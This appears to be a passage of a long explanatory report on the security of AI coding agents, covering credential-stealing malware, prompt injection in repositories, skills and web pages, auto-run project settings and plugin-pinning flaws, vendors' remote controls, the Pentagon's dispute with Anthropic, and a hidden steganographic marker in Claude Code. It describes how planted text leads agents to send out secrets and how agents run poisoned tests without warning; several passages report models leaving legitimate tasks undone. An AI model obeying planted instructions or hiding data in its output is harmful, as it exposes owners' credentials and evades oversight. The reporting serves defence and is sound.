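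Malware can also steal from an agent without running it. *Malware Now Hunts AI Coding Tools* (Vaughan, 2026) reports that the attackers who tampered with the password manager Bitwarden's command-line program in April 2026 treated coding agents as valuable targets. The Next Web's *A popular OpenAI Codex tool with 29,000 weekly downloads* describes an add-on that sent users' Codex access tokens to an outside address for a month. Its developer denied sharing credentials with third parties but did not explain why the add-on needed them. The same article covers a malicious editor extension that took credentials from places including Claude Code's configuration and led to the theft of 3,800 of GitHub's internal repositories. Copying an agent's credentials is more dependable for an attacker than prompting the agent to help, because the model may refuse the prompt.

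### The settings the malware abused

The options for skipping approvals remained available after the Nx attack. The Trivy extension used the same Claude Code option six months later, and *Supply-Chain Poisoning Attacks Against LLM Coding Agent Skill Ecosystems* (2026) reports that Gemini CLI still had an equivalent in April 2026.

A client can't easily reserve such an option for its owner, because malware running under the owner's account has the same rights. Claude Code required users to have accepted the mode beforehand, which stopped some of the Nx runs. But this protected only people who had never used the mode. If someone had already accepted it for their own work, the malware could use it too.

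## Hostile instructions in repositories, plugins and web pages

The Nx attacker had to get a script onto a computer before the script could prompt the agents there. Someone who writes a file, plugin or web page that an agent uses may not need a script. The model may follow instructions planted in what it reads, which is called prompt injection. Or the client may run a command in a project's settings before the model has read anything or the user has agreed to anything. A more careful model would help against prompt injection, but not against commands that the client runs without involving the model.

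### Why models follow planted text

A language model receives its instructions and the material it works on as one stream of text. Most other software keeps the two apart, so a word processor does not delete a file because someone has typed "delete this file" in a letter. ArnoldIT's *The Three LLM Factors that Invite Cyberattacks* (2025) quotes the programmer Simon Willison, who explains that everything given to a model "gets glued together into a sequence of tokens", the short pieces of text that a model processes. The model therefore can't reliably weigh instructions by where they came from.

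The model can't ignore every instruction it finds in a project, either, because the owner wants it to follow many of them, such as those in installation guides and contribution rules. *Who Is Prompt-Injecting Coding Agents?* (Nakibly and Babo, 2026) describes a project called Fleet, whose form for proposing changes contains a hidden request for any agent filling it in to name its tool and model. In the case the paper examines, the agent did so. This was harmless, but the agent's owner had probably never seen the instruction.

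### The lethal trifecta

Willison (2025), in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents*, names three capabilities that are dangerous together: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and a way to send data out. If an agent has all three, an attacker can plant text that leads it to find private data and send that data to the attacker. Removing either the agent's access to private data or its ability to send data out prevents this theft.

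A coding agent on a personal computer usually meets all three conditions in Willison's rule: it can open the owner's files and keys, it reads code and web pages by strangers, and its shell commands can reach the internet. The rule is only about theft, though. An agent with no network access could still follow planted instructions to delete files or add malicious code to the owner's product.

The security company PromptArmor demonstrated such a theft on Antigravity, Google's code editor with a built-in agent. According to Willison's page *21 posts tagged "lethal-trifecta"*, PromptArmor put instructions in type too small for a person to notice on a web page that looked like a technical guide. Google's Gemini model read the page, collected credentials and code from the user's project, and used the agent's browsing tool to send them out.

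### How often prompt injection works

Demonstrations like this one show that an attack is possible, but not that anyone is trying it. Nakibly and Babo, of the security company Radware, looked for real attempts on GitHub. They searched 142.7 million issues, pull requests and comments, two-thirds of them from June to September 2026, for text that GitHub does not display but that an agent receives in full. About 4.9 million items contained such text. Two AI models picked out 13,141 that seemed to address an AI system, but more than half of these contained only text from the projects' own standard forms. The researchers read the remaining 5,251 themselves.

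The search found 2,281 items that addressed AI agents, but only 43 were attacks, or about one in 3.3 million of the items searched. Most of the others were notes from projects to their own agents, limits on what contributors' agents could change, or instructions telling an AI reviewer which language to write in. AI models had labelled 1,019 items as attacks, but manual reading showed that only 32 of them were.

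In 19 of the 43 attacks, the attacker wanted the agent's secrets, such as access tokens. In another 16, the attacker wanted the agent to do them a favour, and in the other eight, they tried to falsify its verdict on an issue or pull request. In one of the 16 favour cases, the owner of a small game on the chat service Discord had a coding agent build features that players requested. A player requested a new command that would also award them a million points, and asked the agent not to mention the points during review.

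More than half of the attacks were aimed at agents that projects run on GitHub, like the one through which an intruder got into Cline. The other 19 were aimed at any coding agent that read the item, which could include one on a personal computer. But 11 of these were posted by a single account to get agents to star and follow its projects. Nakibly and Babo also checked the introductory README files of two million popular projects, which visitors' agents are likely to read. Only four contained attacks, and these were two texts, each appearing in two copies of a project. The lead developer of one project had hidden an instruction for visiting agents to buy a digital token.

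The researchers tested each of the 43 attacks on five models. Each model played the targeted agent and had simulated tools, so nothing it requested ran. Claude Haiku 5.5, Claude Sonnet 5.5, Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.6 Terra followed none of the attacks. GPT-5.6 Luna, the smallest and fastest of the five, followed eight, or 19 per cent. It was most easily misled about verdicts, following four of the eight attacks of that kind. When the researchers removed the hidden text, no model took the attacker's action.

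The stronger models resisted, but they often left the legitimate job undone. Opus returned no answer in 22 of the 43 cases, and Sonnet in 16. A project that wants a cheap agent to sort every new issue also has a reason to choose a small model like Luna, which was the one that failed.

These results probably understate the danger. Each model gave only one response, so attacks that needed several steps could not finish. The search also covered only hidden text and would have missed attacks in visible text, such as the issue title at Cline. But some of the 43 may have been tests by security researchers. Six sent data to services that researchers often use for such tests, and the typical account was almost three years old. In November 2026, 34 of the 43 were still online, where any agent could read them.

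Other studies report very different rates, partly because they count different things. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (2026) describes a public competition in which 2.51 per cent of attempts in coding scenarios succeeded. *AutoRedClaw* (2026) used a fixed set of standard injections, which succeeded 23.3 per cent of the time against Codex with GPT-5.4 and 16.7 per cent against Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Claude Code also completed fewer of its legitimate tasks, 36.7 per cent against 70 per cent for Codex. Even the competition's rate of about one in forty matters, because an attacker who plants text in a popular project may reach thousands of agents.

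Where the text appears also matters. In Saban (2026), *Domain-Conditioned Safety in Frontier Computer-Using Agents*, none of 140 attempts with hand-written injections succeeded against Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4 while they used a web browser. In a separate test of coding agents, the same models followed hostile instructions in "skills" up to 100 per cent of the time. Skills are packages of instructions that users install to teach an agent a particular job. Saban attributes the difference to AI companies concentrating on browsers because so many researchers attack them. Another, simpler reason may be that agents are supposed to follow skills, so an instruction inside one doesn't look out of place.

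Saban also attributes many of the high success rates in earlier papers to injections that researchers had refined with automated methods. The attackers on GitHub might succeed more often against strong models if they refined their injections the same way.

### When the owner's request runs the hostile code

An agent can also carry out an attack without following any planted instruction, if its owner asks it to run a project that contains malicious code. For *Beyond the Payload*, Zhu, Zhao and colleagues (2026) put data-stealing code into copies of 20 real projects. They gave Codex, with GPT-5.4, ordinary jobs in these projects, for a total of 1,920 runs. The agent worked unattended and did not have to ask for approval.

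The code got the data out in 45.5 per cent of runs when the agent was asked to run the project's tests, 24.9 per cent when asked to install and build the project, 14.8 per cent when asked to add a feature, and 8.6 per cent when asked to fix a bug. The last two tasks gave the agent less reason to run the poisoned files. The tasks ranked in a similar order for Codex with GPT-5.5 and for two other agents. Claude Code with Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the most resistant.

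Codex had usually opened the poisoned file before it ran the tests. When agents opened a poisoned file, they warned the user in only 11.3 per cent of test runs, compared with 35.7 per cent of installations. Zhu and colleagues suggest that agents check installation files for problems but treat test files as tools for the job. Adding security rules to the agents' instructions produced more warnings but did not clearly reduce the thefts, because the warning often came after the code had run.

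A developer who ran the same tests by hand without reading them would also have triggered the code. The agent has an advantage over that developer because it can read every file first, but in these experiments it often read the relevant file and continued anyway.

### Commands the client runs by itself

Many coding agents let a project carry its own settings, so that everyone on a team gets the same configuration when they download it. Some of these settings name commands for the client to run. Anyone who can change the project's files can therefore choose a command that will run on other people's computers, unless the client asks first.

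*Caught in the Hook* (Donenfeld and Vanunu, 2026) describes three flaws of this kind in Claude Code. The researchers, who work at the security company Check Point, reported them to Anthropic between July and October 2025. One flaw involved hooks, commands that the client runs automatically at set points in a session. When the researchers started Claude Code in a project with a hostile hook, a dialog asked whether they trusted the folder. According to the dialog, Claude Code might execute files "with your permission", so they expected another request before anything ran, but the command ran as soon as they clicked to proceed. Anthropic fixed this in August 2025 with a clearer warning.

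An attacker could exploit the flaw that Anthropic later published as CVE-2025-59536 (its number in the public catalogue of security flaws) without the user agreeing to anything. A project's settings could approve the project's own MCP servers in advance, and the client then started them while the trust dialog was still waiting for an answer. Anthropic fixed this in September 2025, within three weeks of receiving a report of the flaw.

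The remaining flaw, CVE-2026-21852, exposed the user's API key, the credential the client uses to reach the model. A project could redirect the client's traffic to an attacker's server, again before the user had answered the dialog. The key may also give access to files that a whole team stores with Anthropic, and Donenfeld and Vanunu showed that a thief could read, replace and delete them. Anthropic fixed the flaw in December, two months after the report. The researchers describe no attacks on real users through the three flaws.

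Check Point found a similar problem in OpenAI's Codex. The command-line version ran commands from a project's settings whenever a developer used it in that project, according to TechNadu's *Codex CLI Flaw Allowed Silent Remote Code Execution Through Malicious Repository Configurations*. OpenAI fixed this in version 0.23.0.

Amazon Q Developer had the same weakness in 2026, a year after the wiper incident. Wiz's *MCP Auto-Execution* describes how the agent automatically started MCP servers specified in a project's settings. These servers ran on the developer's computer and could take cloud credentials. AWS's *CVE-2026-12957 and CVE-2026-12958* (2026) traces the flaw to a component that Amazon Q uses in the Visual Studio Code, JetBrains, Eclipse and Visual Studio code editors. AWS fixed the component in version 1.65.0, which most users received automatically. ThreatCluster reports that Amazon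 Q now asks for consent before it starts a project's servers.

In September 2026 the security company Manifold disclosed eight more flaws across seven agents. These involved Git, the program most developers use to track changes to their code, rather than the agents' own settings. A project's Git settings can name a program for Git to run, and coding agents use Git in the background to find out which files have changed. The Hacker News' *Malicious .git Configs Can Make Claude, Codex, Cursor, and Other AI Agents* (2026) explains that an attacker's program named in those settings then ran with the user's full rights, outside the agent's sandbox and without a permission prompt. Manifold stressed that the fault was not in the model. In the agent goose, the command ran before the client had contacted a model.

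This attack worked only if the victim received the project by some means other than an ordinary Git download, such as in a shared archive or on a USB stick, because an ordinary download does not copy the sender's Git settings. In Claude Code and Hermes Agent, the command ran before the user had accepted the trust dialog. In Qwen Code it ran before the user had logged in, and in Grok Build it ran at the first keystroke.

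The makers of goose, Claude Code and Cursor had released fixes by the time of publication, and OpenAI had fixed the same type of flaw in Codex. But when Manifold tested again on 1 September, Hermes Agent, Qwen Code and Grok Build were still vulnerable, and so was Claude Code, through a second route. Anthropic had fixed one version of the problem in November 2025 by making Claude Code wait for the user's answer before it ran Git, but Manifold found that a version from June 2026 again ran Git without waiting. Frequent updates can therefore remove a protection without the user noticing.

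### Plugins that change after review

Plugins give an agent new abilities. Users usually get them from a marketplace, which can review a plugin's code and then "pin" it by recording an identifier for the exact version it reviewed. The agent should then install only that version.

*Plugin4Shell*, published by the security company AIR on 17 September 2026, describes a way around pinning in Claude Code, Codex, GitHub Copilot and Gemini CLI. The agents requested the pinned version but did not check that they had received it. Whoever controlled the plugin's repository could therefore supply different code, and the agent would still report that it had installed the approved version. Victims did not have to click anything, but they did need to have a plugin from that repository. Careful users were exposed too, because the plugin could have passed a genuine review.

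*Plugin4Shell* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Anthropic fixed the flaw in Claude Code 2.1.179 and OpenAI fixed it in Codex 0.146.0. As of 21 September, Microsoft had not released a fix for Copilot, and Google did not plan one for Gemini CLI because it was retiring the product. A marketplace could not fully solve the problem for Copilot and Gemini CLI users, because the faulty check was in the agent.

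AIR calls this the first supply-chain vulnerability of the AI agent ecosystem, which seems inconsistent with the earlier incidents at Amazon and Cline. AIR also sells its own plugin marketplace, so it has an interest in others' failings. Still, its earlier work does suggest that an attacker could realistically gain control of a plugin's repository. AIR says a malicious skill it built as a test spread to more than 26,000 agents. It also reports that 925 existing skills were hijacked through their repositories, affecting 134,000 agents.

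### Planted text that changes the settings

An attacker can combine prompt injection with a settings flaw. The planted text only has to get the model to edit a settings file, which is normal work for a coding agent, rather than run a suspicious command. The editor then runs what the file specifies.

Because of a flaw in Amazon's code editor Kiro, planted instructions could lead its agent to write to files that the editor acts on when someone opens the folder (GCVE, *CVE-2026-10591*, 2026). Amazon fixed it in version 0.11. The US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency had recorded no exploitation when it assessed the flaw in June 2026.

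The security researcher Ari Marzouk found more than 30 flaws in AI code editors and add-ons, including GitHub Copilot, Cursor, Junie and Windsurf, and named the collection "IDEsaster". According to SC Media's summary, Marzouk says the makers of these tools had not considered the older editors underneath them. Those editors have features that were safe enough when only a person could use them, but now an agent can use them too.

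Attackers already tamper with agents' settings, as the Mini Shai-Hulud worm does, but that worm has to be running on the computer first.

### Does trusting a folder mean accepting the risk?

Several vendors have argued that a user who tells the client to trust a folder has accepted what the folder may do. AWS makes this point in its bulletin on Amazon Q, noting that the flaw "requires the user to trust the workspace when prompted". But Wiz says in its summary that a developer only had to open a malicious repository. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the developer had to open the repository and trust it, after which Amazon Q needed nothing more from the developer.

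The vendors have a reasonable case. A developer who trusts a project will probably build it and run its tests, and either could execute hostile code without an agent. More dialogs might not help much if people click through them.

Researchers have been frustrated by vendors' responses to such reports. *When AI Tools Become the Backdoor*, by the security company Cymulate, describes reports about Cursor's command-line agent, Kiro, the Codex desktop app and Gemini CLI, in which an injection could cause commands to run when the user reopened a project. Cymulate says that GitHub was the only vendor to examine its findings properly, while others dismissed them or shifted responsibility to users. It adds that the tools with the most serious problems remained vulnerable.

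Anthropic has also closed two reports about Claude Code as "Informative", a label for reports that a company does not intend to treat as vulnerabilities. It compared the behaviour to a Git feature that runs a helper program to fetch passwords. Phoenix Security's *Claude Code leak to vulnerability Three CVEs in Claude Code CLI* accepts the comparison but concludes that the behaviour should be treated as a vulnerability, because Git's feature has led to seven CVE entries since 2020 and Git's developers added protections after each one.

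The vendors' argument fails when the client acts on a project's settings before the user has answered, as it did in two of Check Point's three cases and in some of Manifold's. Code editors had this flaw before coding agents did. According to The Hacker News, the security company Sonar found the same bypass in versions of Visual Studio Code before 1.63.1 and of JetBrains editors before 2021.3.1. Both flaws have CVE identifiers, one from 2021 and one from 2022.

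When the user does answer before any code runs, the wording of the question matters. Someone who read that Claude Code would execute files "with your permission" had good reason to think they would be asked again. Anthropic rewrote that dialog, and AWS added a separate question about MCP servers, so both companies changed what a user's consent covered. But the wording can also get worse. Adversa AI's *TrustFall* reports that after a later change to Claude Code's trust dialog, a downloaded project could run code outside the sandbox once the user pressed a single key. On automated build systems, where nobody is present to answer, the code could run without any keypress.

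Marzouk advises developers to use AI editors only with projects they trust. This is sound advice but hard to follow, because developers often open an unfamiliar project to find out whether they can trust it, and reading a lot of unfamiliar code is one of the most useful things an agent can do.

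## What a vendor can change from a distance

A vendor can change its own coding agent directly, whereas the attackers in the cases so far had to steal a key, plant text or get a victim to open a hostile project. The vendor can release a new version of the client, alter the settings the client fetches, turn features on or off, or replace the model on its servers. When a vendor keeps the client's source code secret, outsiders learn about these controls mostly from the vendor's own documentation. In March 2026, Anthropic accidentally published the source code of Claude Code, which gave outsiders another way to learn about its controls.

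### The Claude Code leak

On 31 March, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code on npm. The package included a source map, a debugging file that links a program's compressed code to its original source code. Axios' *Anthropic leaked 500,000 lines of its own source code* reports that this file pointed to an archive on Anthropic's cloud storage, which held the full source code. Chaofan Shou quickly noticed the leak, and within hours developers had copied the code across GitHub and begun analyzing it. The leaked code contained nearly 2,000 files and more than 512,000 lines, according to The Hacker News (2026).

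Anthropic called the leak "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach", and said it exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials. Claude Code's source had now leaked twice in just over a year. Fortune (2026) also reports that days earlier, Anthropic had left nearly 3,000 other files open to the public, including a draft announcement of its Mythos model.

Anthropic published a file by mistake in a routine update. Unlike at Amazon and Cline, no intruder had broken into the release channel, and the leak hurt Anthropic more than its users. But a mistake that harmed users could reach them the same way.

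Much of what developers found in the code was unfinished. AkitaOnRails (2026), a developer's blog, counts 44 switches for features that Anthropic had built but not released. One of these, Kairos, was an assistant that would run constantly, keep logs and act without being asked. Other code was already active in the client, including some that, according to Scientific American's *WTF, Anthropic’s Claude Code keeps track of every time you swear*, appears to scan users' prompts for signs of frustration.

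The Register's *Claude Code source leak reveals how much info Anthropic can hoover up* (2026) concludes that Claude Code "pretty much has the run of any device where it's installed". This is broadly true, mainly because the client has the rights of the user who starts it. The article acknowledges that Claude Code lacks the deep, lasting access of a rootkit, a kind of malware that hides inside the operating system. It matters more who can change what the client does with the user's rights after installation.

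### New versions of the client

An update gives the vendor the most control, because it can replace any part of the client. Users who leave automatic updates on agree in advance to whatever the vendor ships.

Anthropic releases updates often. The leaked version was 2.1.88, and by November 2026 Anthropic's documentation mentioned version 2.1.314. If Anthropic skipped no numbers, it released almost one version a day in between. Even a careful user could not read that much code, and a company's security team would struggle to.

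Updates can also change what the client asks the user. Until version 2.1.251, a company's administrators could send employees settings that weakened Claude Code's sandbox, and the client applied them without asking. Since that version, the client has asked the user to approve such settings. Version 2.1.260 removed the request for approval of standing instructions from administrators. Anthropic's explanation is that these instructions are text for the model, not commands, and that the client still checks permissions when the model acts on them. Anthropic documents both changes, but a user would have to look for them.

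Someone who turns off automatic updates to avoid a bad release may stay exposed to a known flaw, because fixes also arrive as updates. Amazon delivered a fix for Amazon Q this way in 2026.

### Settings that the client fetches every hour

Businesses on Anthropic's Team and Enterprise plans can centrally control the settings of their employees' copies of Claude Code. An "Owner" of the business's account writes the settings on an Anthropic web page. Each employee's copy fetches them from Anthropic's servers when it starts and checks for changes every hour. With a few exceptions, these settings override the employee's own.

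These remote settings can block certain commands, set the model, and add MCP servers, hooks and standing instructions. The same settings apply to everyone in the organisation.

In a terminal session, employees must approve hooks and other settings that run commands, redirect network traffic or weaken the sandbox. If they refuse, Claude Code closes, so someone who needs it for work has little choice. The choice of model, most feature switches and standing instructions do not require approval.

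Claude Code also can't show the approval dialog in the chat panel of its Visual Studio Code extension, in the desktop app's Code tab, or when it runs unattended. In those cases, it applies the settings, including any hooks, for that run without approval, so an employee who uses only the editor might never be asked to approve them.

The customer writes the settings, but the client depends on Anthropic's servers to deliver them faithfully. Anyone who took over an Owner's account could change the settings for a whole company, and Anthropic advises customers to give the Owner role only to people they trust. Someone who controlled Anthropic's servers could presumably change the settings for many companies at once.

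Anthropic has added a safeguard against bad settings saved on the employee's computer. The client keeps a copy of the settings from the last successful fetch, but it doesn't use any saved network addresses or credentials until the server has confirmed them. Otherwise, a tampered copy could redirect the request meant to check it. The safeguard can't help if the server itself sends harmful settings. Customers can also consult a log that records each change and the account and device that made it.

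Anthropic offers this system only to business customers and describes it as "not a security boundary", since users can bypass it without administrator rights on computers their employer doesn't manage. For example, if a user connects Claude Code to another company's model service, the client doesn't fetch the settings. For stronger enforcement, Anthropic recommends that employers install the settings through their own device-management systems. Anthropic's servers then don't have to deliver them.

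OpenAI's Codex has a comparable settings file for administrators, called requirements.toml. PromptArmor's *Claude managed-settings.json · Codex requirements.toml* covers the controls for both products. Customers can't learn everything the vendor can change from such a file, because it contains only the settings the vendor has chosen to offer.

### Feature flags

A feature flag is a switch in a program's code that turns a feature on or off. Some flags get their value from a server while the program is running, so the vendor can flip them at any moment, for everyone or for a chosen group, without releasing a new version. Companies often use them to try a feature on a few people first, or to withdraw one that has gone wrong.

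The 44 flags in the leaked code seem to work differently. AkitaOnRails and *Inside Claude Code*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, both report that the flags for unreleased features "compile to false" in the public version. This means Anthropic fixes their value when it builds the client and would have to release another version to turn the features on, so these flags give it no control that it doesn't already have through updates.

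The evidence for flags that Anthropic can flip remotely is weaker. *Claude Code Leak*, a blog post aimed at journalists, repeats a claim by the website Modem Guides that the code contains six or more "remote killswitches" that can force certain behaviour. The first example concerns bypassing permissions, but the summary is second-hand and omits the most important detail, whether the switch turns the bypass on or off.

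The blog post doesn't make clear whether the kill switch lets Anthropic disable the mode in which Claude Code skips permission prompts, enable it, or both. A kill switch normally turns something off, and disabling the mode could protect people from malware like the Nx script, which depended on it. If Anthropic can enable the mode, it could remove the prompts from someone's computer without asking.

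Anthropic documents one way it can stop a client from working. It can require the client software at a business customer to load that customer's settings before a session starts. A developer whose sign-in has expired then has to log in again first, and one whose computer has neither the settings nor a recent saved copy can't start at all. The requirement is meant to keep the employer's rules in force.

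### The model on the vendor's servers

A vendor that runs the model can change it without touching the user's computer. It can switch to a newer model, rewrite the instructions that the server adds, or block certain requests. Codex users depend on OpenAI in this way too, since its server supplies the system message. Vendors usually announce new models, but users have no direct way to notice a small change in hidden instructions.

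A changed model has less power than a changed client, because the client's permission rules still apply to the model. That protection is weaker when an automatic reviewer makes the permission decisions, because the reviewer is also a model, and a vendor that supplies both models can change both.

*Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, describes how Anthropic already limits the commercial version of Claude. Its safeguards check for harmful activity as it happens and can sometimes intervene. In 2025, the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention found that the commercial model refused some of the agency's prompts, and Anthropic worked with the government and other companies to fix this. The court found no sign that the agency thought Anthropic had introduced the limits maliciously or even carelessly.

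### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

The same court order comes from a dispute in which the US government claimed that Anthropic could turn its own model against the military. The Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had been using Claude under terms that ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 it began demanding the right to use Claude for all lawful purposes. Anthropic gave up most of its other restrictions but kept these two.

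On 3 March 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth formally designated Anthropic a "supply chain risk" under two laws. The designations barred the company from defence contracts. Anthropic challenged one in a federal court in California and the other in the federal appeals court in Washington, D.C.

In a March filing quoted in Engadget's *Defense Department says Anthropic poses 'unacceptable risk' to national security*, the government argued that Anthropic might disable its technology or alter the model's behaviour "before or during ongoing warfighting operations" if the company felt that someone was crossing its "red lines". In a four-page memo, Under Secretary Emil Michael also warned that the model could contain hidden biases or backdoors.

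In April the D.C. Circuit appeals court asked both sides whether and how Anthropic could affect its models before or after delivering them. In its *Brief of Petitioner* (2026), Anthropic answered that it had "no back door or remote kill switch" once a model was running inside a secure government system. It said its staff could not log in to change or disable the model, or see how the military used it. The model would not change by itself, and Anthropic could not secretly send it an update. Anthropic acknowledged that it could influence a model before deployment, but said the government tests each one before approving it.

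The appeals judges heard the case on 19 May. Judge Karen Henderson saw no evidence of malice and called the designation "a spectacular overreach", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). Judge Gregory Katsas was more sympathetic to the government. He said that even without a kill switch, the department would have an unpredictable model and would soon need a newer one from the same company. The government's lawyer, Sharon Swingle, suggested that the main issue was trust.

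Katsas had a point. Anthropic's answer deals well with the fear that the company might interfere during an operation, but less well with the fear that it might build something harmful into the next model. The government's tests are supposed to catch that, so this part of the answer depends on how good the tests are.

The two courts then reached opposite results. On 27 August, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims, finding that the government had unlawfully punished the company for criticising it. By then, the government had backed away from its argument about backdoor access. It also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model.

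On 25 September, the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation by two votes to one. CCIA's *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) explains that the law covers companies that "manipulate" a system, and that the majority took this to mean skilfully operating or controlling it, even without a bad motive. Henderson dissented, arguing that Congress was worried about deliberate subversion by deceptive means, and that the majority had made a supply chain risk of any contractor able and willing to enforce limits that the department finds unreasonable. CCIA, a technology industry group that supported Anthropic in the case, also criticises the ruling.

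Anthropic asked the court on 13 October to reconsider. Morse (2026) expected the full court to rehear the case because it had reversed similar rulings in three major cases since 2018 (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, 20 November).

### Why the answer does not cover a laptop

Anthropic's statement that it has no kill switch applies to models running inside secure government systems. An ordinary copy of Claude Code differs in almost every way that mattered to the courts.

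| | Claude in a secure military system | Claude Code on an ordinary laptop |
|---|---|---|
| Where the model runs | Inside a system the government controls | Usually on Anthropic's servers |
| Whether Anthropic receives the user's requests | No | Usually yes, since the model needs them to answer |
| How a new model comes into use | The government tests and approves it first | Anthropic can introduce it on its servers |
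| What the safeguards can do | Record risk scores that Anthropic cannot see, but not intervene | Detect activity Anthropic considers harmful and sometimes intervene |
| How the software on the user's side changes | Anthropic cannot send changes by itself | Through updates and, for business customers, remote settings |

Anthropic could disable Claude Code on a laptop without a backdoor. The client sends the conversation to a server at every step of a task, so Anthropic could stop responding. It could also change what the agent does by releasing an update or altering the model. For most customers, then, Anthropic can affect its product after delivery, unlike in the case where the D.C. Circuit raised that question.

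The Register also distinguished classified systems from ordinary ones. Briefly's *Claude Code's source reveals extent of system access* quotes The Register's line that "For everyone else, Claude has vast powers." The distinction is right, but the line confuses Claude the model with Anthropic the company, and only Anthropic can rewrite the client.

Anthropic lets companies use Claude through Amazon's, Google's or Microsoft's cloud services and deliver settings from their own server. Anthropic's servers then no longer deliver the settings, but the company still gets the client from Anthropic and does not gain control over updates.

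### Ability and intent

These controls have legitimate uses. An hourly settings check lets an employer ban a dangerous command across the whole company within hours, and automatic updates fix security holes that a computer's owner would never have heard of. Having such controls does not make Anthropic or any other vendor a saboteur. Showing that a vendor had used one as a weapon would require evidence of a harmful change it had sent. The developers and reporters who examined the leaked code raised concerns about privacy and secrecy, but their accounts do not describe such a change. They examined only one version, so their findings can't establish what a later version contains or what a server might send.

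The Pentagon had little evidence of intent either. Lin noted that on 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael was still negotiating with Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and wrote that they were "very close". She found this hard to reconcile with Michael's description of the company as a hostile party. Anthropic argued that a real saboteur would have accepted the government's terms and secretly subverted the system instead of arguing about the terms in public. This is a good argument about Anthropic's motives, but it is irrelevant to what the company could do to a laptop.

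A vendor's good intentions also help only while the vendor is free to act on them. Intruders have already published code through Amazon and Cline, and a government might try to compel a company to do something it would otherwise refuse. On 24 February, Hegseth warned Anthropic that he might invoke the Defense Production Act, which lets the government direct private industry for national defence, to make the company supply Claude without its restrictions. He was talking about the military's own use of Claude, not about personal computers, but Anthropic also writes the updates for Claude Code.

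## Claude Code's hidden marker and China's backdoor warning

On 2 April 2026, two days after the Claude Code leak, Anthropic released version 2.1.91 of the client with a new hidden function that marked requests to the model from some users who seemed to have links with China. Outsiders took almost three months to find it, and in July a Chinese government agency called it a backdoor.

### How developers found it

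On 30 June the Reddit user LegitMichel777 wrote that Anthropic had embedded spyware in Claude Code. The Decoder's *Hidden code in Claude Code secretly flagged Chinese users* credits this post with exposing the function first. *Secret Claude tracker shocks users after Anthropic’s anti-surveillance stance* (Belanger, 2026) credits a web developer known as Thereallo, who published a technical analysis the same day.

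In *Claude Code Is Steganographically Marking Requests*, Thereallo describes taking apart version 2.1.196 of Claude Code out of concern for privacy. Thereallo argues that a program that can read a developer's files and run commands ought to be "boring", but this one contained odd code that rewrote the date.

Another developer, Schmalbach (2026), soon confirmed the finding in *Claude Code Is Quietly Fingerprinting China-Linked API Routers*, which compared several versions of the client. Version 2.1.90 inserted the date as plain text, while 2.1.91 passed it through a new function, which was still there in 2.1.196. Schmalbach ran the function's logic with different settings and reproduced the altered lines that the others had described, but did not record live traffic. The Chinese security company Antiy later found the same logic with its own analysis tool.

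### How the marker worked

Claude Code includes a line with today's date in the text it sends to the model. It also has a setting that can send requests to a server other than Anthropic's. Some companies use this setting to pass employees' requests through their own gateway, and some resellers use it to sell access to Claude. A function in Claude Code did not change the date line if the setting was empty or pointed to Anthropic's usual address.

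Otherwise, the client compared the server's address with a list of 147 domains belonging to Chinese internet companies and to services that seemed to relay or resell Claude. The first entry, "cn", matched every address ending in .cn. The client also looked in the address for any of 11 keywords, mostly the names of Chinese AI developers such as DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu. One keyword was the name of another developer, MiniMax, spelled backwards. Finally, the client checked whether the computer's time zone was set to Shanghai or Urumqi, the two zones for mainland China.

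Anthropic had scrambled both lists, so searching the program for a name like "deepseek" would not have found them. Schmalbach considers the scrambling too weak to count as serious encryption.

The client recorded the results in the punctuation of the date line.

| What the client found | What it changed |
|---|---|
| No match in the server's address | Nothing; it used the ordinary apostrophe in "Today's" |
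| A listed domain | It used a second kind of apostrophe |
| A listed keyword | It used a third kind |
| A listed domain and a listed keyword | It used a fourth kind |
| A time zone of Shanghai or Urumqi | It wrote the date with slashes instead of hyphens |

The four apostrophes look almost the same on a screen, but a computer stores them as different characters. Hiding information inside something that looks innocent is called steganography.

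The date line was a useful place to hide the marker because a reseller has to pass the user's text on to Anthropic to get an answer, whereas it could easily have dropped a separate field labelled "server address". A reseller that knew about the marker could still have removed it, and Schmalbach points out that whether the marker reached Anthropic depended on the server in between.

The function checked a clock setting and a server name, and only for people who had changed the server. It did not look up the user's internet address or check for a VPN, a service that hides where a connection comes from. It would therefore mark someone in Berlin whose company ran a gateway at a .cn address, but not someone in Shanghai who reached Anthropic's own server through a VPN. Reports that the code tracked users' locations are too broad.

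### How much information it carried

With four possible apostrophes and two date formats, the date line can take 4 × 2 = 8 forms. The choice among them carries at most log₂ 8 = 3 bits of information, or three yes-or-no answers. A computer normally uses eight bits to store one letter of English text.

The average request carried much less than three bits, because most requests had the ordinary date line, which gave Anthropic almost no information. If 95 per cent of requests had the ordinary line and the seven other versions shared the rest equally, the average would be about 0.4 bits per request. The ordinary line was also ambiguous, since it could come from someone using Anthropic's server or another server that matched nothing on the lists.

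The marker's three bits could not identify which of the 147 domains had matched, because that would have taken at least eight bits. The same settings always produced the same marker, so the information did not build up over time. The function had no way to send a file, a password or a line of the user's code.

A small amount of information can matter if the recipient knows whom it concerns. The code Thereallo published shows that the client put the user's email address, when it had one, in the same block of text as the date. If Anthropic could link a request to an account, a single bit suggesting that the account worked through a Chinese AI company might be enough for it to investigate or close the account.

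### Anthropic's explanation

Thariq Shihipar, an engineer on the Claude Code team, replied on X the same day. He called the function "an experiment we launched in March" and said it was meant to stop unauthorised resellers from abusing accounts and to protect against distillation. Distillation means training one AI model on the answers of another, which can be much cheaper than developing the same abilities independently. He said the team had since built stronger protections, had been meaning to remove the function "for a while", and would do so in the next day's release.

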